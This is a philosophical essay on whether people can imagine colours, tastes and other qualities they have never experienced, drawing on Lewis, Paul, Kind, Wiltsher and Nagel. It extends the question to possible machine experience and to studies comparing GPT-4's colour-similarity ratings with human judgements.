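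Lewis's machine shows how someone could know every fact about a taste and still be unable to imagine it, but it doesn't show that people are built this way. He makes an exception for anyone in whom the experience, or a counterfeit trace of it, has been produced artificially. The person needs only the right template, and tasting the spread is the usual way to get one. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988) he lists the abilities as remembering, imagining and recognising an experience, and calls having the experience "the best way or perhaps the only way" to find out what it is like.

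The missing blue suggests that people have a modest ability to make templates for themselves. Someone with templates for two neighbouring blues can apparently produce one for the shade between them. If so, a strict version of the limit, that nobody can imagine any quality before experiencing it, is false. A defender of Lewis needs to explain why people can imagine the missing blue without having experienced it, but not the taste of Vegemite.

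L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) offers an answer, which Amy Kind quotes and criticises in *What Imagination Teaches* (2018). Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as by reading about it, listening to other people or trying to imagine it. Her examples include becoming a parent and eating durian, a strong-smelling fruit. She also uses a simplified version of Mary, who has never seen colours but has no special scientific knowledge. Eating another strawberry does not count, even if it tastes slightly sharper than any the person has eaten before, because it is not a new kind of experience.

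Paul would presumably treat the missing blue like the strawberry and Fred's colour like the durian. But it is hard to say what makes a type of experience new. Kind asks whether eating a canary melon is a new type of experience for someone who has eaten other melons, or eating a pear for someone who has eaten apples. An experienced climber may say that Everest changed her life, but she had already climbed dangerous mountains and used ice axes and oxygen. If her experience is of a new type only because the mountain was Everest, then eating this particular strawberry is a new type of experience as well.

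Kind acknowledges that some kinds of experience may still be fundamentally new despite these borderline cases. But the cases suggest that calling an experience "a new kind" does not explain why nobody can imagine it. For colours, the number of dimensions gives a more precise answer, because Fred's colour, unlike a missing shade, does not lie on dimensions the person already knows.

### Building up from related experiences

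Kind thinks imagination can reach much further than Paul allows. She starts from ordinary decisions. A shopper who has forgotten her paint samples can imagine each sofa against her newly painted walls, and a hiker can imagine an unfamiliar desert trail by adding to, subtracting from and modifying her memories of others. Kind calls this imaginative scaffolding, and it can be useful without being infallible. *How imagining having an experience can deliver information* (2024) gives a similar example, in which someone imagines what it would be like to have better sound on a television.

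According to Kind, people give up on the harder cases too soon. Imagining is a skill, and few people have spent hours trying to imagine parental love before having a child. She mentions a street performer, about five feet eight inches tall, who can fold himself into a glass box measuring 17 by 20 by 20 inches. Most people could not do this, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody can. She also cites the inventor Nikola Tesla, who said he could design and run machines in his head, and Satoshi Kamiya, who designs elaborate origami by picturing the finished figure and unfolding it in his mind.

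These examples make it more plausible that some people are far better than others at imagining things, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can imagine a quality they have never experienced. Tesla's machines were complex arrangements of parts whose shapes and movements he already understood, and Hume never denied that the mind can make new arrangements. The performer does something very unusual with joints that everyone has. Kind's argument works best for experiences such as parental love, which have many parts and develop over time. A person may already know some of those parts from loving her own parents or a friend.

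The missing shade of blue is an easy case for scaffolding because the person can work towards it from the neighbouring shade on either side. If both attempts lead to the same shade, she has some reason to trust the result.

Imagining a new flavour is harder, but may still be possible. Kind suggests that even the taste of durian might be complex enough to break down into smaller parts. Suppose someone describes an unfamiliar fruit as having the texture of custard, the sweetness of a ripe banana and a faint smell of onions. A person who knows all three can try to imagine them together, and she might get quite close if the description is complete. If the fruit also has a smell unlike any she knows, scaffolding won't help her imagine that smell. Ingredients can also change one another, so she may not be able to work out how the whole will taste even from a complete list. Experience with similar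 combinations should help, and a professional cook might do much better than someone who has the same ingredients in her kitchen but seldom mixes them.

Such attempts may partly succeed. Lee (2023), in *Knowing what it's like*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like ranges from exact to approximate, and that Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, had some knowledge of what it is like. He presumably knew what salty things taste like, for example. If Lee is right, people can know roughly what durian tastes like before they eat it, which is less than Kind hopes for but more than Paul allows.

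Dividing the task into smaller steps does not help a trichromat imagine Fred's colour. Suppose that ten equal steps lead from ordinary red to red2. Starting from red, she can imagine it yellower, bluer, paler or darker, but none of these changes is the first step towards red2. That step, though small, differs from red in exactly the way that the whole series does. If she kept picturing red and called it the first step, she would be almost right, but this would not help her with the second, and by the tenth she would still be picturing red.

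Kind admits that Mary's first sight of red seems out of imagination's reach in a way that parental love does not, and that the same may be true of a new sense, such as one for magnetism. But she is not quite ready to rule out Mary imagining red, and borrows an analogy from Paul Churchland. Untrained listeners hear a chord as a single undivided sound, but a trained musician can hear an unfamiliar chord in her head if told its notes. Churchland asks whether sensations of colour might also have an internal structure that nobody has noticed yet. If they do, Kind thinks Mary could perhaps use that structure to work from the experiences she has had to the ones she hasn't.

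For the analogy to hold, red would need more than internal structure. The musician can imagine the chord because she has already heard notes like the ones in it. Structure would help Mary only if the elements of red also occurred in the blacks, whites and greys she has seen. Lightness does, but it cannot by itself distinguish a red from a grey. Kind does not claim to have shown that Mary can succeed, and says that perhaps Mary can't, even in principle. Kind adds that Mary would then be an exception, and not a very important one for someone deciding whether to have children. But Mary's case is the one that matters for the question of whether people can imagine new colours.

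### Material to blend, or a skill to learn

Scaffolding starts from past experience, and Nick Wiltsher's chapter *Imagining novel colours* (2024), in Íngrid Vendrell Ferran and Christiana Werner's collection *Imagination and Experience*, compares two accounts of what that experience contributes. On one account, experience supplies qualitative material that imagination blends. On the other, which Wiltsher defends and traces to Lewis, a person learns from experience how to do the blending. She develops the ability to conceive of a space of possible experiences, which would include qualities she has never experienced.

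Putting the first account into numbers shows how far material alone could help someone imagine an unseen colour. Suppose that a trichromat remembers each colour as four numbers, which stand for lightness, vividness, hue and Fred's additional dimension. The fourth number is 0 for everything she has seen.

Blending two memories means averaging them. If two neighbouring blues have a lightness of 40 and 44, and are otherwise alike, their average is the missing blue at 42. If the most vivid orange she has seen has a vividness of 8, no average of her memories will go above 8, so blending cannot produce the more vivid "hyperbolic" orange that Churchland described. She could reach it if she could also repeat a difference. Repeating the step from 6 to 8 would take her from 8 to 10, which is much like Hume's augmenting. But neither operation can move the fourth number from 0, because the average of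 0 and 0 is 0, and so is the difference between them.

On the skill account, her ability to imagine an unseen colour depends on how well she understands the ways colours can vary. The predictions in the last column follow one interpretation of Wiltsher's general claim, which leaves some room for others.

| What is new | If experience supplies material | If experience develops a skill |
|---|---|---|
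| A gap in a known series | She can fill it by blending the neighbours | She can fill it if she has learned how the series varies |
| A value beyond the range | Blending alone cannot reach it, but repeating a difference can | She can reach it if she conceives of the series as continuing |
| A new dimension | Nothing she has seen contains any of it, so she cannot reach it | Her experience has not taught her to conceive of it, but the account leaves open whether anything else could |

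The two accounts mostly agree about which colours an ordinary person can imagine, but they differ more about who can imagine them. A woman who gained her sight this morning and has seen only two blues has all the material she needs for the shade between them. But if experience works by developing a skill, she probably cannot imagine that shade yet, because she has learned very little from two samples about how colours vary. This might explain why Hume gave his man thirty years' experience of colours, a detail that puzzled Johnson.

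The blending and skill accounts also differ over reddish green. The people in the stabilised-image experiments had seen red and green all their lives, yet reportedly could not imagine a mixture of the two until they had seen one. If imagination needed only colours to blend, they should have succeeded. The skill account fits better, because ordinary colour space has no direct path from red to green, so a person who had learned her way around it would not know where to put the mixture. A defender of blending could reply that the visual system prevents these two colours from combining, even in imagination. The observers were also remembering earlier failures, so the case supports the skill account only modestly.

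Wiltsher also draws on less familiar examples, including hallucinations, the design of flavours and the Wagner tuba, a brass instrument made to give Richard Wagner a sound that his orchestra lacked. Flavour design might help his case because a designer is probably better than an ordinary diner at predicting how a new combination will taste, even if both have tasted the same ingredients. The designer could be more skilled, or could remember the ingredients more exactly and so have better material for imagining the combination.

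The accounts give different reasons why a trichromat fails to imagine a colour that requires a new dimension. If imagination can only rearrange what a person has already experienced, no amount of practice will let her imagine Fred's colour. But it makes sense to ask whether she could acquire the ability without seeing the colour if what she lacks is a skill. She could learn to reason about Fred's colour space, as a mathematician can learn to reason about four-dimensional shapes without having seen any. However, that would only give her a better description of red2, and the skill account does not specify what she would have to practise in order to picture it.

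A trichromat may need only a brief experience of a new colour to imagine others related to it. If surgeons gave her Fred's optical system and showed her a single sample of red2, she could probably then imagine paler and darker versions, and perhaps an orange with a touch of red2 in it. Both accounts allow for this. On one, she has gained an ingredient, and on the other, she has begun to learn a new way colours can differ.

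### How she could know that she was right

Tesla could build a machine and see whether it ran, but someone who has tried to imagine a colour has no comparable test until she sees it. The obvious check then is whether it looks the way she expected.

Her answer would be hard to assess. Seeing the colour might replace her earlier image, so that she sincerely but wrongly remembered having expected exactly this. She could not prevent this by recording the image beforehand, because she could write down only a description. Kind reports that a few people at her talks said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before having children, and all of them said they had got it more or less right. That is encouraging, but they were also comparing their experience with a memory of what they had expected, and they may have been the people most willing to speak up.

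Asking Mary to choose among samples would be better. Suppose an experimenter shows her four unlabelled patches, in red, yellow, green and blue, all equally light and vivid. She has to match each patch to the image she formed for one of the four colour names. There are 24 ways to pair four names with four patches, so someone guessing would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting them all right.

But Mary could narrow down her guesses. If she noticed which patches look opposed, only the eight arrangements of the colour square would remain, and she would have a one in eight chance of being right without having pictured anything. If she also knows that red and yellow look warm, she may be able to rule out several of the eight. With enough facts of this kind she could name all four patches correctly by reasoning alone, so her success is weaker evidence of imagination the more she knows about colour.

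Fred's colour would make an even worse test. After the transplant, a person who knew that she was about to see a novel hue could pick out red2 simply because she had never seen anything like it. The experimenter would need to show her several unfamiliar hues and ask which one she had imagined. A trichromat's new visual system might not provide several, although Thompson thinks it would provide at least two.

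Recognition can also fail even when imagination has succeeded. An image is usually fainter and less stable than the colour itself, and it may have faded by the time she sees the sample. If she had pictured a slightly orange red, she might say that the real red looked different, even though she had come very close. On Lee's view of this kind of knowledge, her answer would not be a simple failure. Asking how far the sample was from what she expected, and in which direction, would be more informative. For a missing blue, she could easily say that it was a little lighter than she had thought. But if she had been picturing ordinary red when she tried to imagine red2, she might only be able to say that red2 was different in a way she had not thought of.

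A person might also imagine the right quality by luck. Suppose that Jackson's original Mary, whose brain is normal, is trying to picture red when random activity in her visual cortex gives her an image of exactly that colour, which she can then call up whenever she likes. She has now imagined red without having seen anything red, and she may well recognise it when she leaves the room. But if someone asked her before she left whether the image was the colour of tomatoes or grass, she would have no good reason to choose either.

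It is not clear whether Lucky Mary knows what it is like to see red. She seems to have most of the abilities that Lewis lists, and his exception for counterfeit traces could well cover her. Yuri Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, discusses two plausible requirements for this kind of knowledge, that a person must have had the experience and that she must know an answer to the question of what it is like. Lucky Mary meets neither very well. She has never seen red, and although she has the right answer in front of her, she doesn't know that it is the answer. It seems best to say that she has imagined red without knowing that she has.

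Lucky Mary's case shows why it matters how someone arrives at an image. Kind leaves open whether imagination can justify a belief about an experience or only suggest one, and whether a person who imagines an unfamiliar kind of love produces exactly the quality she would later feel. For a missing shade, the method provides some justification. Someone who has pictured a blue halfway between two others can compare it with both, and can try again if one step looks bigger than the other. Lucky Mary can compare her image only with a description.

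Someone trying to picture Fred's colour might conceivably be lucky in the same way, but only if a trichromat's brain can produce the necessary activity. Jackson's transplant suggests that it might, if the recipient would need new eyes but no new brain parts. Even then, a strange hue she imagined might be red2, its opposite, or something that nobody, including Fred, has ever seen. If it seemed warm and looked neither reddish, yellowish, greenish nor bluish, it would fit much of what Fred had told her, but a different hue might fit equally well, so she could not be sure that it was his colour.

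## A machine with qualities that no human has had

Jackson could imagine surgeons passing Fred's colour on to someone else because Fred and the recipient are both human. A machine might have a quality that no operation could pass on to a person. Suppose that two machines have experiences. The first has five kinds of light sensor and uses all five signals independently, so its colour space has five dimensions, two more than a trichromat's. The second monitors traffic on a computer network, and its qualities belong to no human sense.

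Nobody knows whether any existing machine has experiences. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to disagreement about what consciousness depends on. Researchers can disagree even when they start from the same theory. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely among its parts. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that two analyses based on this theory reached opposite conclusions about present systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) combines competing theories in a single model. Its results for current language models vary by a factor of nearly a hundred between two interpretations of those systems, and by a further factor of nearly ten depending on the weight given to each theory.

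*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it. AI systems have changed a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to what philosophers think now.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which Butlin and colleagues proposed in 2025. They assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, derive indicators of it from theories about the human brain, and look for those indicators in AI systems. Even a clear result would be evidence only about whether a system had experience, not about what that experience was like.

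### Four grades of unfamiliar quality

If the two machines do have experiences, their qualities could be more or less remote from ours.

| Grade | What people can do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Unimagined | Anyone with ordinary colour vision could imagine it, but nobody has | An unseen blue in a part of the first machine's colour space that matches ours |
| Shared by some | Some people have it, or could have it after treatment | A difference that depends on a fourth signal like cDa29's |
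| Describable only | No human nervous system could produce it, but people can describe its place among other qualities | A colour that differs from a tetrachromat's colours along a fifth dimension |
| Indescribable | People cannot even describe its place among other qualities | A quality of the second machine whose relations to its other qualities are beyond human understanding |

It is often unclear which grade a quality belongs to. If the laser that produced olo could give a trichromat a usable fourth signal, a more elaborate version might add a fifth, and then some people could have the first machine's colours. Surgeons might add artificial tissue to the brain, but at some point the result would no longer be a human nervous system. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, raises a related doubt about whether it means anything to suppose that he had the internal constitution of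 a bat.

A quality can be easy to describe even if it belongs to no human sense. Researchers could find out which patterns of network traffic the second machine treats as similar, and map its qualities much as Jordan and colleagues mapped the painted discs. A quality would be indescribable only if it had no relations to other qualities, or if people could not understand the relations it had. The simplest case would be a machine with a single quality that never varied. People could still refer to that quality as the one this machine has, and say what causes it and how long it lasts.

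Nagel separates facts that people happen never to understand from facts that they could not understand however long the species lasted. He says transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them. A blue that nobody has imagined is like those numbers before Cantor, because people have missed it only by accident. A quality that no human nervous system could produce is permanently beyond human experience and probably beyond human imagination, but it is less clearly beyond human concepts.

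### From imagination to concepts

Someone who thinks that human concepts stop where human imagination stops could argue as follows:

1. A person can imagine a quality only if she has experienced the dimension it lies on.
2. A person can have a concept of a quality only if she can imagine it.
3. So a person cannot have a concept of a quality that lies on a dimension she has never experienced.

If the argument works, nobody could have a concept of the first machine's additional colours, and most people could not have a concept of whatever the fourth cone adds for cDa29. The first premise fits most of the cases so far. It may have exceptions, such as Lucky Mary, and on the skill account of imagination, people might be able to learn to picture a new colour without seeing it. But there is no good evidence that anyone has done this, so it seems reasonable to grant the premise. Most of the disagreement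 is about the second premise.

Nagel makes the best-known argument for a similar claim. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, using the echoes of their high-frequency shrieks to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. Nagel can imagine having webbed arms and poor sight, catching insects in his mouth and spending the day upside down in an attic. But this tells him only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, and he wants to know what it is like for the bat. He says that adding to his own experience, subtracting from it or combining parts of it does not help, though Kind's hiker uses much the same operations to imagine a new trail.

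Nagel concludes that people can form only a schematic conception of a bat's experience. They can describe sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception and suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear or hunger, but they cannot conceive of the specific character of these experiences. In a note, he comes close to stating the second premise when he writes that even forming a conception of what it is like to be a bat requires taking up the bat's point of view.

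In the same note, Nagel treats the limit as a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and he suggests that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's more refined sonar. Partly understanding the bat's point of view would give them a rough conception of its experience. Bat sonar may therefore be less remote than it first appears, since some people already have a simple form of it.

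The philosopher Laurence BonJour separates several ideas in Nagel's essay, including the idea that people may be unable to acquire the right concepts and a more elusive contrast between subjective and objective points of view. Only the first matters for the argument here, and accounts that treat phenomenal concepts as recognitional give it some support. On these accounts, a person has a phenomenal concept of red because she can recognise red by how it looks, without relying on a definition. Someone who has never seen red has nothing to recognise, so she cannot get the concept by reading about it.

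However, recognising a quality is different from imagining it. Many people recognise the smell of a friend's house when they walk in but cannot imagine it elsewhere. On a recognitional account, therefore, having a concept of a quality depends on having experienced it, not on being able to imagine it. A defender of the argument could accept this and drop the appeal to imagination. People cannot experience the first machine's additional colours, so they would still lack recognitional concepts of them.

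The stronger objection is that not all concepts are recognitional. "The quality that the first machine has when only its fifth sensor responds" picks out a quality, provided there is exactly one, just as "the colour she sees there" can pick out a colour that the speaker cannot picture. Nagel himself relies on an indirect concept of this kind when he says that a bat's experience has a specific character beyond our ability to conceive.

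A structural description goes further, and Nagel ends his essay by asking for one. He proposes an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences, at least in part, to beings who could not have them, without relying on empathy or imagination. He has little hope for comparisons such as likening red to the sound of a trumpet, but thinks structural features of perception might be easier to convey. He expects such descriptions to reach a limit eventually. Even so, he seems to accept the second premise only as a description of how people think now, because he hopes they will develop concepts that don't depend on imagination.

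According to The Ethics Centre's *Ethics explainer what is it like to be a bat*, Daniel Dennett went further and held that outside observation could reveal the most important features of a bat's consciousness. His claim is hard to assess without some agreement on which features are important. But even on Nagel's more cautious view, the second premise looks false if "concept" covers every way of thinking about a quality. If it covers only phenomenal concepts, the premise is more plausible, but the conclusion is then little more than the claim that people cannot think about these qualities in the way that requires having had them.

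### What a map of qualities leaves open

How much a structural description achieves depends partly on the structure's shape. Suppose the second machine has just four qualities, A, B, C and D, and treats them as if they were at the corners of a square, in that order. Neighbouring corners are 1 unit apart, and opposite corners about 1.41.

A quarter turn of the square moves A to B's corner, B to C's, C to D's and D to A's. A and B are still 1 apart, A and C are still 1.41 apart, and the distances between the other four pairs are also unchanged. Counting flips, eight arrangements fit the distances equally well. The distances therefore don't determine which letter belongs at which corner, just as a blind person could not tell from similarities alone which corner was red.

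The difficulty disappears if the machine has a fifth quality, E, inside the square but off-centre. Suppose E is 0.45 units from A, 0.63 from D, 0.89 from B and 1 from C. No turn or flip of the square now preserves all the distances, and "the corner nearest to E" describes only A.

Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, generalizes this reasoning. He considers every exchange of labels in a quality space that leaves the structure of the space unchanged, and puts two labels in the same class if one of these exchanges turns one into the other. When researchers compare different subjects, they can identify the class but not a particular member of it. The four corners of the plain square form a single class, but when E is present, every quality has its own class.

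Designers could easily build a machine with a more regular colour space than ours. The forum post *inverting qualia with group theory* considers swapping the red, green and blue channels that specify a colour. Three channels can be ordered in six ways, and five in 120. If the first machine's designers had treated all five signals alike, each of the 120 orders might preserve every distance between its colours. Human colour space is less regular. For example, the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. Structure might therefore rule out fewer possibilities for the colour experience of a machine with a regular colour space than for a person's.

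Adding E let us work out which position each letter occupies in the irregular structure, but five entirely different qualities could have the same distances between them. Macpherson made this point about the tetrachromat's colours. If part of the first machine's colour space matches ours, a description of its colours might at least start from some that trichromats see. The second machine's map has no such starting point, and someone could learn every distance on it without learning what any of its qualities is like.

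### Structuralist replies

A structuralist can answer that the relations make up the quality, so someone who knew all of them would not be missing anything. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, distinguish two ways relations could affect what an experience is like. On the more modest version, the only relations a person experiences are those between qualities she is currently experiencing, such as a red beside an orange. Fleming and Shea compare this to a thermometer, which shows one temperature without representing how it relates to others.

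On the bolder version, which Newall quotes, the whole space of possible qualities affects each experience. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If the map were larger or smaller, the same dot would represent something different. On this view, a creature that could only ever see one flash of light would not see it as any particular colour.

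The bolder version would change the table of grades. The first machine's blues, like the tetrachromat's, would all differ at least slightly from ours, so people could not imagine any of them exactly. But a machine with a single unvarying quality would be less mysterious, because if relations supply most of a quality's character, a quality without relations has little character for a description to leave out.

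Fleming and Shea suggest a test in which an experimenter changes the structure of a creature's activity space and then exactly reproduces an earlier pattern of activity. If the bolder version is right, the creature's experience should be different even though the pattern is the same. They mention an experiment in which training strengthened the connections between two points in the visual field and also changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. The result is suggestive, but it concerns spatial distances and could not show that a quality consists only of its relations.

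Fleming and Shea do not claim that it does. They distinguish the existence of quality spaces from metaphysical structuralism, the thesis that an experience's relations to other experiences make it the type of experience it is. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) are sympathetic to the thesis but base their method on the weaker claim that brain activity must preserve an experience's structure to count as its neural correlate. Negro (2025), in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, opposes the thesis.

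The square shows both the appeal of the metaphysical thesis and a problem with it. A structuralist can say that the quarter turn changes only the letters, so there is no further question about which quality is really A. But A and B have the same pattern of relations, since each has two neighbours and one opposite. If relations alone make a quality what it is, it is hard to say why A and B are different. She can answer that they are two qualities because there is a distance between them, just as two identical chairs are two because they stand a metre apart. This explains why there are two qualities, but not why having one would be unlike having the other.

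David Rosenthal ties qualities to their role in perception, and uses quality spaces first to represent the stimuli a creature can tell apart. On a view like his, people might learn a good deal about the second machine's qualities by testing which patterns of traffic it could distinguish, even though they lacked its sense. Structuralists and their critics disagree about whether that knowledge would be complete.

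Another problem is which structure to use. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* discusses Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell that people can always arrange two sets so that their structures match. For example, four memory cells in any computer would form a square if somebody defined the "distances" between them in the right way. The usual reply is that only certain relations count, such as similarities between qualities and distances between patterns of brain activity.

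That is a reasonable reply for brains, where researchers have some evidence about which distances matter. Fleming and Shea report that distances between patterns of activity in visual area V4 reflect how similar colours look, whereas those in an earlier area, V1, do not. For a machine, nobody knows which internal distances would matter, or whether any would. Paßler and Doerig (2024) argue in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that what a pattern of activity contributes to experience also depends on the computations around it, so a match in structure is not enough even for brains.

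### Colour similarity in language models

Researchers have compared the structure of colour judgements in people and machines, though not in machines with unfamiliar senses. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness. The participants saw pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different the two colours looked, from 0 to 7. The researchers then had two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate all 4,278 pairs, giving them only the six-character codes that specify colours on a screen. They averaged five runs for each model.

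An earlier study of 23 colours by Marjieh and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.8 between people's ratings and a model's. But a high correlation may mean only that both rate reds as similar to each other and different from blues. Kawakita and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which a program received two sets of distances without colour labels and searched for the pairing of colours that made the distances agree best.

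For example, suppose people put colours A and B 2 units apart, A and C 6 apart, and B and C 5 apart. In a model, X and Y are 6 apart, X and Z are 5 apart, and Y and Z are 2 apart. Only one pairing matches all three distances, with A as Y, B as Z and C as X. With four colours at the corners of a square, eight pairings would fit equally well, so the method can succeed only if the structure is fairly irregular.

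| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours paired correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour differences | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB, distances between screen values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would give about 1.1%, or one colour in 93. GPT-4's result corresponds to 85 correct colours, which is remarkable for a model that worked from codes. The result also seems to rule out the simple explanation that GPT-4 calculated distances with one of the two formulas, since neither formula did much better than chance on the harder test. The match was slightly worse when the researchers showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

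The result also gives the structuralist some support, because it suggests that human colour similarities are irregular enough for distances alone to fix nearly every colour's position. But the participants were from an English-speaking region and the models had probably learned mostly from English text, so a shared culture may explain some of the agreement. Kawakita and colleagues also point out that they compared only answers, so GPT-4's internal representation of colour might be quite unlike ours.

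*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that researchers have made related findings with other language models. It also describes a study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used the same two methods to compare sixteen networks with human judgements. CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, matched the human judgements most closely.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines the internal representations of language models, which Kawakita and colleagues could not do with GPT-4. The internal arrangement of colours was most like LAB in the early and middle stages of processing and became less like it towards the output. The resemblance was stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "red". This is evidence that the models represent some colour structure internally. But it does not establish that their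 arrangement of colours resembles people's in detail, because LAB is a formula whose distances had failed to pick out the right colours in people's ratings.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares people and models using a game that connects words with colours. It uses nonsense words as a baseline and finds that the models' errors with real words often reflect built-in biases towards certain colours. A model's choice of colour therefore does not always show what it has learned about the word.

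### Why a match is not evidence of a quality

Even if a future model's answers matched people's for all 93 colours, this would not be good evidence that it experienced any of them. A printed table of the participants' average ratings would match perfectly, and nobody would expect the table to see colours.

The comparison with colour-blind people supports the same point. Their ratings matched those of typical viewers for 7 of the 93 colours, compared with 85 for GPT-4. But they do experience colour, and on most accounts they see some of the same blues and yellows as everyone else. It would be odd to conclude that GPT-4's experience of colour is more like a typical person's than theirs is.

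A match would be evidence of experience only if it were more likely in a model that had experience than in one that had none. Training makes a match likely in both, because people write a great deal about which colours resemble each other, and even blind people learn much of this from language. *AI and Consciousness* adds that developers train current systems to mimic what people say, including what they say about their own experiences. A system that reports experiences could therefore be playing the role of a conscious person without having any experience.

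The same training would also lead a language model with unfamiliar qualities of its own to describe colours as people do, so its ratings would not reveal those qualities. The first machine could provide better evidence by judging lights that look identical to trichromats, because human writing contains very little about how such lights differ. If its judgements followed an orderly pattern in five dimensions, researchers would have good evidence that it used five signals. They could map its colour space, but they would still have to establish separately that it experienced anything.

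### Whether there is a quality to be ignorant of

Nobody seriously doubts that a pure orange light looks some way to cDa29. She is human, her eyes and brain developed much as other people's do, and the known difference is a hybrid gene for one of her cone pigments. The difference she detects may be a new hue or only a finer shade, but trichromats who cannot picture it have good reason to think there is something they don't know.

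Nagel uses the same kind of reasoning about bats. He assumes that they have experience because they are mammals, and says he chose them over wasps or flounders because people gradually lose confidence that an animal has experience as it becomes more distantly related to us. A machine is not related to us, though it may share some of the brain's computations. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether that is enough for experience.

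Some philosophers would say that there might be no fact about a machine's quality, in which case nothing is hidden. The machine might have no experience, or it might have experience without any fact about which qualities it has. Suppose the machine with four qualities stores them as the numbers 1 to 4. Its engineers change every 1 to 2, every 2 to 3, every 3 to 4 and every 4 to 1, including the numbers in its memory, and adjust the rest of the program so that the machine behaves exactly as before. It is hard to see what could make it true rather than false that its qualities have changed places.

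With people, we could at least ask whether the same kind of brain activity occurred before and after the change. We could ask the same about the machine's circuits, but we have no reason to link any particular activity in them to any particular quality. *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, the abstract of a talk, supports part of this view, arguing that only the part of a quality space that its symmetries leave unchanged has a well-defined referent. If so, a word such as "A" would not pick out the quality of one corner of the plain square in a way that different subjects could share.

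The natural reply is that something can exist even if words cannot pick it out. Kleiner accepts that nobody can say in shared terms why a subject had one quality in a class instead of another, but holds that there is a fact about it for the subject. Nagel makes a similar point by imagining intelligent Martians whose minds cannot conceive of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and we know this because we have the experience ourselves.

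The reply seems right about any machine that has experience. The fact that we couldn't describe its qualities would be a poor reason to deny that it had them. But Nagel's argument is persuasive largely because we know what our own experience is like, and we have no such knowledge of a machine. So the argument supports a conditional claim, that if a machine has experience, it could have definite qualities that no human could ever identify.

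If the engineers instead changed the numbers that come from the sensors but left the memory alone, the machine would report that the traffic it used to sense as 1 now seemed to be 2. Kleiner treats the ability to recognise earlier qualities as a basic feature of experiencing subjects, so if the machine were such a subject, the report could be a sign that its qualities had changed. But a simple program with no experience could print the same message by comparing the incoming number with a stored one. Without some other reason to think that the machine had experiences, the report would show only that the numbers had changed.
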